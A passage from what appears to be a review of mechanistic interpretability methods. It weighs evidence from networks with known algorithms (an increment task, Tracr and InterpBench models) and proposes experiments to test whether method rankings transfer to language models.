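As the theory predicts, the copied bit scored highest in an attention layer, and the carry and the output scored highest in an MLP layer. The scores stayed at 0.95 or above from 8 bits to 24. During training, the variables appeared around the time the network began to generalise, first the copied bit, then the carry, then the output.

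The controls support some claims better than others. When Lu and colleagues tested the increment algorithm on a network trained to subtract 1, the copied bit still scored 0.97, but the carry's score fell to 0.54. This is good evidence that the carry found by DAS was not an artifact of the method. They also replaced the exclusive "or" in the last step with "and" or "or", and the output variable's score fell to chance. But those versions give wrong answers to the task, so they aren't rival explanations of a network that gets every answer right.

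A real alternative would be a different algorithm for the task, such as finding the last 0 in the number and flipping every bit from there onwards. The carry at position $k$ is 1 exactly when the last 0 is at or before $k$, so a swap that changes the carry at one position could succeed in either kind of network. The scores are evidence that the networks represent a carry, but they don't show how the networks compute it.

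The swaps also don't test whether the output stays the same when the variable does. Lu and colleagues drew only pairs of inputs on which the variable differs, so under this algorithm every swap should flip the output bit.

Lu and colleagues present sparse autoencoders as a second line of evidence. For each variable, they found a feature that correlated with it at 0.93 or more and pointed in nearly the same direction as the one found with DAS. They trained the autoencoder without using the variables. But they used the variables to pick the best of 1,024 features, so the result doesn't show that someone could discover the variables with an autoencoder alone.

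Several of Huang and colleagues' decompiled programs also matched algorithms that other researchers had proposed on theoretical grounds, including the one for copying a list without repeats. Ordinary training on a single task can therefore produce clean, compact algorithms, so models with known algorithms aren't unrealistic merely because those algorithms are short.

These results still come from small networks trained on a single task. Lu and colleagues leave open whether each variable would keep its own direction in a larger network trained on many tasks. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because its training data vary so much. But they think language models may plausibly contain short sub-programs for particular algorithmic tasks, and cite the induction heads that other researchers have found in these models.

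If they are right, known-algorithm models may be good stand-ins for some parts of a language model and poor ones for the rest. A method would also first have to find where such a sub-program begins and ends, which can't be tested on a model that consists entirely of one program. Tracr and most InterpBench models also lack layer normalisation, but this may matter less than it seems. Huang and colleagues cite work in which language models were fine-tuned to use a linear replacement for it, with little loss in performance.

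### Experiments that would measure transfer

Researchers could find out which differences matter by adding them one at a time to a model whose algorithm is known. They would start with a single planted program, then run the same methods and score them the same way before and after each addition. If the ranking of methods hardly changed as the models became more realistic, it would be more reasonable to expect the same ranking in a language model.

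Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits in each model, and Anders and Garriga-Alonso have begun doing this. A tester could build one, two, four or eight programs into transformers of the same size and test whether a method can find the circuit for just one of them. Some components should serve several programs and others only one. A method that only separates active components from inactive ones would do well with one program but get steadily worse as the number of programs grew.

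**Variables in superposition.** The tester could give the network more variables than dimensions and set the overlap between their directions. Even a perfect method might then have an IIA below 1. Suppose the directions for two variables have a dot product of 0.3. A swap that changes the value along the first direction by 1 also shifts the value later layers read for the second variable by 0.3. This will sometimes change the output when, under the algorithm, it should stay the same. The tester would therefore have to measure the IIA of the planted directions first and compare each method with that ceiling. Gupta and colleagues also propose training networks whose variables occupy subspaces instead of whole heads, which would make this test possible with strict training.

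If redundancy explains why single heads have so little effect in GPT-2, the tester could build it into the test model by training two heads to carry the same variable, so that either one is enough. The correct grouping has to include both heads and should mark them as substitutes.

Other networks could have two groupings that pass every swap equally well, as the compiled sorting network does at the boundary between attention layer 1 and MLP layer 1. The tester would accept either grouping, but would also rerun the method on different input samples and record how often its answer changes. A researcher who gets a different grouping on every run with a language model can't tell whether the model supports several groupings or the method is unreliable, unless somebody has measured how much the method's answer varies on networks with only one right answer.

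Naturally trained networks like Lu and colleagues' could provide an intermediate test between planted programs and language models. We know their algorithms with less certainty than planted ones, but nobody shaped their weights to suit a test. They would be most useful for testing circuit discovery and grouping methods, since using them to test DAS would be circular.

Lindner and colleagues propose a test in which researchers replace some of a trained model's components with compiled ones. If four heads in a language model carry the position and identity of a repeated name, a small compiled module that computes those two variables should be able to replace them. The researcher would have to write the module's output in the directions that later layers read, so a failure could mean that either the encoding or the grouping is wrong. Success across many kinds of prompt would be strong evidence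 that the two variables capture what those heads contribute to the task.
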